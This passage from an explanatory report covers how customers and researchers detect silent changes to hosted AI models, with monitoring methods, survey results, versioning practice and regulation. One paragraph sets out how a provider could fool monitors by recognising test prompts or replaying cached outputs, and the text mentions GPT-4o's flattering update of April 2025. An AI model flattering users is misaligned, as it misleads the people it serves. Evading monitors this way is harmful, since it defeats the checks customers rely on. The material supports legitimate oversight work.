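The costs are for sampling one endpoint hourly at the prices Chauvin and colleagues assumed for GPT-4.1. The new method's big advantage is its low cost. Its lead over the algebra quiz is less certain because their intervals overlap considerably.

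The differences were clearer for small changes. When the researchers removed weights, the new method reliably detected a loss of about 0.1%, while the quiz needed a loss of about 6% and model equality testing needed a loss of half the weights. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a common way to adjust a model with less computation, because it changes the weights much less than full training does.

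These results may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers mixed their requests with other traffic to imitate a busy server, but they didn't imitate a provider that spreads requests across different kinds of hardware. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

The price matters because monitoring has to continue for a long time. An earlier project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day with a set of benchmarks. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

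### 37 suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues used their method to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. Testing this often required a much stricter threshold than usual, because a 5% false alarm rate would have produced about 227 false alarms a day. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

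They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model, so the number of separate events is probably slightly lower. The table adds together the monitoring time for all endpoints, so monitoring two endpoints for the same six months counts as one year.

| Provider | Endpoints | Years of monitoring | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
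| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes. This is partly because most of the endpoints served open models, but their rate of change was also higher. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three suspected changes in 11.3 years of monitoring, or about 0.3 a year. The other providers, which mainly host open models, had 34 in 31.5 years, or about 1.1 a year. Each host can alter its own copy of an open model and the software around it, even though the published weights don't change.

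OpenAI's result also supports the idea that most of the varying system fingerprints Ristea and Mavroudis collected reflected different machines, although the two surveys covered different months.

The survey probably missed many smaller changes. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The survey would not have reported the gap of 0.09 in the earlier example, no matter how steady the endpoint was.

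But a large S doesn't always mean that users would notice a difference. The formula gives every token equal weight, including those the model almost never chooses. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 0.03%, the change adds more than 1 to the sum, although the token is still extremely rare. In one case at Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text.

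### What the tests can miss

Log-probability tracking works only if a provider returns log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent a request to every endpoint on OpenRouter and found that only 164 of the 710 that responded, or 23%, returned them. Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that didn't offer them in March 2025.

For such services, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method called B3IT that needs only the text of the answers. It searches for prompts to which two different first tokens are almost equally likely. If the model gives the first token a score that is higher than the second token's by d, then at temperature T it chooses the first with probability

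1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose a small update changes d from 0.01 to −0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability falls only from 50.2% to 49.8%, which would take a huge number of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.005, it falls from 88% to 12%, and a few dozen requests would probably be enough. In laboratory tests, B3IT detected changes about as well as methods that use log probabilities, at one thirtieth the cost of the next best method that uses only text.

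A method that relies on one short prompt can also miss changes that affect only certain requests, such as a new filter for questions about viruses or a rule that routes biology questions from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. Chauvin and colleagues expect most realistic changes to affect the first token, which is reasonable for new weights but less so for filters and routing.

A provider that wants to hide a change could recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model, or store old log probabilities for the prompt "x" and keep returning them. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that trains its new model to give the same answers as the old one to the questions it expects from testers. Using varied, ordinary questions makes all of these methods harder but makes testing more expensive. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test can reliably catch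 a determined provider.

Ordinary product decisions can also hinder monitoring. During one hour on September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, this would raise the cost of monitoring an endpoint from $0.14 to about $1.72 a year. That is still cheap, and there is no evidence that OpenAI made the change to prevent monitoring.

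Detecting a change doesn't identify its cause, so Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their method as a cheap alarm that prompts a more thorough investigation. After an alarm, a customer could rerun its own tests, such as those of medical advice or refusals, to find out whether the change matters for its work.

To learn what changed, the customer would usually have to ask the provider. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies after detecting some earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

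## Recording and announcing version changes

Testers and customers can record their own part of a system's configuration, but for the rest they depend on what the provider tells them.

### What a version record contains

An evaluation record should let someone else repeat the test. A deployment record should show which system the company approved, so that staff can tell when the system in use no longer matches it. An incident report should help an investigator find out, perhaps months later, what produced a bad answer. All three share much of the same content.

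The table shows a short incident record for an invented case in which a pharmacy's online assistant told a customer that two medicines were safe to take together without looking up either one.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier requested | claude-sonnet-4-5 |
| Identifier returned | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 |
| Pinned? | No, the requested name is an alias |
| Host | Anthropic's own API |
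| Date and time | October 14, 2026, 09:12 UTC |
| API version | 2023-06-01 |
| System prompt | Version 14, with its hash; full text in the pharmacy's files |
| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 800 tokens |
| Tools | Search of the product database, updated October 12 |
| Raw output | Full conversation saved, including the model's calls to tools |

The saved tool calls matter most here because they show that the model never searched the database. Without them, an investigator might blame the database for being out of date. The returned identifier shows which snapshot the alias pointed to, but the investigator has to trust the provider to report it accurately.

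Anthropic retired this snapshot on November 30, 2026. An investigator who opened the case in December could no longer send it the same question through Anthropic's API, but could still see what happened from the saved conversation.

The record includes a hash of the system prompt because a company may not want to publish the text. If the company later shows the text to an investigator, the investigator can use the hash to confirm that nobody has edited it. But nobody can recover a lost prompt from its hash, so the company also has to keep the text.

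tairc recommends that an evaluation record include the versions of the test set, the scoring code, the instructions to human reviewers and any AI model that scored the answers. If the system searches a collection of documents, the record should also include the documents' versions and the search settings. tairc also suggests marking each published result as, for example, current for a named snapshot, provisionally applicable to a successor, or expired.

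The settings worth recording have changed recently. Many older studies report the temperature, but OpenAI doesn't let customers set it for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic removed the setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026. Reasoning effort is now often more important to record. Both companies now let customers change it mid-conversation, so recording it once per conversation may not be enough.

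Testers should also keep their own copies of their records. OpenAI scheduled its tools for storing prompts and running evaluations to shut down on November 30, 2026, after about six months' notice. A team that had kept its only records there could have lost them.

Chatbot users can't see most of this information. They can still note the model's label in the menu, the date and time, and their subscription, and save the whole conversation.

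### How three providers announce changes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish changelogs and retirement dates, but they treat old names differently. The table covers their services for developers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names meant to move | Aliases such as chat-latest | Short names of models before version 4.6 | Names ending in "latest" |
| How they move | OpenAI logs the update | Typically within a week of a new snapshot | After two weeks' notice by email |
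| Minimum notice of retirement | 6 months for most models, 3 for specialized ones, sometimes 2 weeks for previews | 60 days | 2 weeks for previews |
| Requests to a retired model | Fail | Fail | Fail or go to a newer model |

In its best alias notices, OpenAI tells customers how to keep using the previous version. When it moved gpt-realtime-mini to a new snapshot in January 2026, it named the new snapshot and gave the identifier of the old one for anyone who still needed it. Its notices for chat-latest don't name a snapshot, so customers can learn when the model changed but not which version came before or after.

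OpenAI sometimes gives less notice of a retirement than its general policy suggests. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on January 14, 2027. Its policy gives generally available models at least six months' notice unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, and OpenAI doesn't say on that page whether either reason applied. The shutdown will remove three of the four dated snapshots that Ristea and Mavroudis surveyed, so nobody will be able to repeat that part of their study through the standard API.

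According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, retired models return an error on Anthropic's own API, and customers can export a record of the models each of their programs has used. The usual notice before retirement is now 60 days, down from at least six months in the 2025 version of the page. Claude Opus 4.5 got exactly 60 days, from November 23, 2026, to January 22, 2027.

Anthropic records its changes in several logs. Its *Claude Platform release notes* cover the API and refer readers elsewhere for changes to the Claude apps and Claude Code. A programmer who read only the API notes in spring 2026 would have been looking in the wrong place for information about the faults in Claude Code.

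Google's documentation makes a weaker commitment to fixed versions. Google recommends "stable" models for most products but says only that they "usually don't change". Its policy is to move each "latest" alias with every new release of that type of model. Google's changelog records that gemini-flash-latest moved in January and May 2026. Its entries for the new Flash models of July, August and September don't mention the alias, so a researcher who used it that autumn can't tell from the changelog which model answered.

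### When a retired name leads to another model

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a generally available model on August 13, 2026. Eight weeks later, on October 8, it announced that requests for gemini-3.7-flash were going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers who had chosen that specific version, as Google advises, were by then using a different model.

The replacement can also come from a different tier. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, reports that from December 1, 2026, requests for gemini-2.5-pro went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google had announced the change on November 2, after saying in September that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would keep serving them until further notice.

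Google published the dates and the new versions, so these changes aren't silent. But a customer who misses the notice may see no obvious sign that the old name now leads to a different model, whereas an error would stop the program and force somebody to choose a replacement.

Redirecting requests avoids sudden errors, which could be worse than a somewhat different answer for a service that helps people in distress, for example. Providers could let each customer choose in advance between an error and a named replacement. Google's practice varies. According to the *model versions* page for its cloud platform, requests to a retired model typically return an error.

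### The cost of pinning

Pinning gives customers time to test a new version before they adopt it, but it doesn't let them avoid new versions forever. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available on Anthropic's API for about 14 months. A customer who stayed on Claude Opus 4.5 until its retirement would move to Claude Opus 5.5, the replacement Anthropic recommends, and get the changes from five releases at once. If something broke, it would be harder to tell which release caused it.

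Customers who pin a version also miss improvements to the weights. If a developer trains a model to resist a newly discovered attack, the fix normally arrives under a new identifier, and anyone who stays on the old one remains exposed. But pinning also protects customers from new faults. Companies that had pinned an older GPT-4o snapshot in April 2025, for example, didn't get the flattering version.

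Fixes made outside a model's weights can reach all customers, as happened with the image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol. Customers who had pinned a version benefited from the fix but had to repeat any image tests, so pinning does not remove the need for monitoring.

Researchers lose more than most customers when a company retires a model, because a newer model can't replace the one they are studying. Anthropic acknowledges this loss, has committed to preserving its models' weights, and lets researchers apply for continued access to Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Both options require the company's approval, which is awkward for researchers checking that company's claims.

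### Three triggers for disclosure

Laws and codes often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining those words. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that are more specific, each with its own consequence.

- A capability trigger applies if a change moves scores on a set of benchmarks past a threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or introduces a new dangerous ability. The provider would have to repeat the full safety evaluation.
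- A drift trigger applies if the model's answers to a large set of prompts shift past a threshold, for example in their general content or in how often they follow a required format. The provider would have to update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies if the provider changes a system prompt, filter, search system, routing rule, tool, tokenizer or limit on computation. The provider would have to log the change publicly within a set time.

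They don't specify which behaviors should count or how large a shift is needed. We can still try the triggers on past changes, though the results below are matters of judgment.

| Change | Trigger that would probably apply |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o became flattering, April 2025 | Drift |
| Someone edited Grok's system prompt without permission, May 2025 | Component, once xAI knew |
| OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster with the same weights, February 2026 | None |
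| Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, March 2026 | Component |
| A bug discarded Claude's earlier reasoning, March 2026 | Drift, if the tests included sessions left idle for over an hour |

The list of components doesn't include the weights, so a provider could retrain a model without having to announce it, as long as its scores and answers stayed within the thresholds. The capability trigger might well have missed GPT-4o's flattery, as OpenAI's own tests did. Adding "any new weights" to the list would be simple and would have covered that update without anyone having to measure flattery.

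Component triggers are the easiest to apply because they require no testing. They would also produce the most notices, because they would cover every small adjustment to a filter, even one that didn't affect behavior. Customers who receive daily notices will probably stop reading them, much as hospital staff get used to dismissing warnings. A searchable log, with emails only for larger changes, might avoid this.

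Providers may also tune their models to the reference tests while behavior changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall raise this objection themselves and suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones. But if the questions change each time, new scores are hard to compare with old ones, and a provider can see secret questions when they are sent through its API.

tairc's advice on testing partly solves the first problem. It recommends one set of questions that never changes, to detect movement, and another that testers keep renewing, to cover new risks. A provider could still tune its model to the fixed set, but a growing gap between the two sets would then be a reason for suspicion.

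Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith, since many providers' terms restrict benchmarking. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. That notice should come after the test, because a provider that knew about the test in advance could temporarily improve its service.

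### Tests that an update must pass

Customers can set their own conditions for accepting a new version. Chishti and colleagues describe a process for this:

1. The company writes down what the model must do, with a measurable threshold for each requirement.
2. It groups its test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause, so that a better average can't hide a serious new fault.
3. It runs each prompt several times on the new version and saves the results with the identifier and the time.
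4. If any group misses its threshold, the company holds the update for review. Staff might rewrite the prompts, change the surrounding software or switch to a fallback.

For a programming assistant, they suggest requiring a pass rate above 95% on database code, correct formatting every time and no security violations. Their example of a recorded snapshot is "gpt-4-turbo" with a date and time. That name is an alias, which shows how easily even a careful record can omit the version.

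Thresholds of 100% are harder to use than they look. Suppose a model formats 99.5% of its answers correctly and the company tests 200 answers. The chance that all 200 are correct is

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The company would reject the new version 63% of the time, even if it was exactly as good as the old one. A short test, by contrast, can accept a worse version. A model that gets the format wrong 5% of the time would pass a test of eight answers about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). It is usually better to decide in advance how large a decline is acceptable and run both versions on the same prompts.

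When Chishti and colleagues tried their approach on Claude models, they found differences that could break a customer's software. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. But they worked by hand through Anthropic's web interface, which didn't give exact versions. They also didn't measure how many failures their approach would prevent in a working product, or how often it would block a good update.

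Customers can use these tests to delay an update only if they can keep using the old version. With a pinned snapshot, they have the provider's notice period to test the replacement. When a provider silently changes a filter or redirects a retired name, customers are already using the new system by the time they test it. The tests can then only alert them to problems, and their fallback has to be a different model, preferably one they have already tested.

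### What laws and standards require

Some rules require companies to inform a regulator, and others the public. Only public information helps a researcher or journalist identify which system a finding describes. The table covers the main rules as adopted by the end of 2025.

| Rule | What the company must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, model documentation form | The model's identifier, its public versions and evidence of authenticity | Regulators on request; companies that build on the model get part of it |
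| EU code of practice, safety chapter | An updated risk report after material changes to the most advanced models | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| California's SB 53, transparency reports | A report on each new or "substantially modified" frontier model | The public |
| California's SB 53, incident reports | Notice of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | A state agency |
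| US rules on identifying medical devices | The software's version, as part of the device's identifier | Users of the device |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Of these rules, its documentation form comes closest to requiring a chain of custody. The form's examples of evidence of authenticity are a secure hash for a downloadable model and the endpoint's web address for a hosted service. The address is much weaker evidence, because it can stay the same while the provider replaces everything behind it. The code encourages companies to publish the form's contents but doesn't require them to.

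The code's safety chapter covers some changes outside the weights. For example, giving a model new tools or more computation for its answers can be a reason to update its risk report. The European Commission's separate guidelines on who counts as a model's provider are narrower. A company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Rewriting a system prompt uses no training computation, so it doesn't count towards that threshold, however much it changes the answers.

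SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, creates a stronger duty to the public by requiring developers to publish a report before or when they release a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and the largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks. But the law doesn't define "substantially modified" or require the report to name the exact snapshot. A company could therefore comply without making clear which model identifier its risk assessment applies to.

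American medical device rules require downloadable software that counts as a medical device to include its version number in its identifier and to display the identifier at startup or in a menu. A doctor who reports a fault can then copy the identifier from the screen. A chatbot could have a similar "About" screen showing the model snapshot, the version of the system prompt and the date of the last change.

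The FDA also lets makers of AI-enabled devices submit a plan that describes each change they intend to make, how they will test it and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. The planned tests resemble the customer's update tests, except that a regulator reviews them in advance. The rules cover products intended for medical use, so they generally don't apply to a general-purpose chatbot just because people ask it about their health. A manufacturer would also struggle to keep a device within its plan if the device relied on a hosted model that the provider could change at any time.

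Reporting standards for evaluations are voluntary. Abraham and Bucknall mention STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, and Audit Cards, which describe the context and methods of an audit. Under the 2025 CHART guideline in medicine, researchers studying chatbots should report the model's version, how they accessed it and the dates of their questions. Many published studies left out details like these.

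### Whether records and notices reduce errors

No study appears to have shown that version records, advance notices, disclosure triggers or update tests reduce misattribution.

European drug regulation suggests that a legal duty may not be enough even to get the information recorded. Since 2012, EU law has required member states to ensure that reports of side effects from biological medicines identify the product by name and batch number where appropriate. But Vermeer and colleagues examined reports from 2011 to mid-2016 and found batch numbers missing about as often as in earlier years. Part of that period came before the law took effect, and the duty may have helped in some countries, but it didn't solve the problem.

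AI companies could attach the model snapshot and the date to every complaint submitted through the product, so that users don't have to find and copy the version themselves. To test whether this helps, a company could turn it on for a random half of its users and ask investigators without access to its internal logs to identify the system behind each complaint. It could then check their answers against the logs and count the mistakes in each group.
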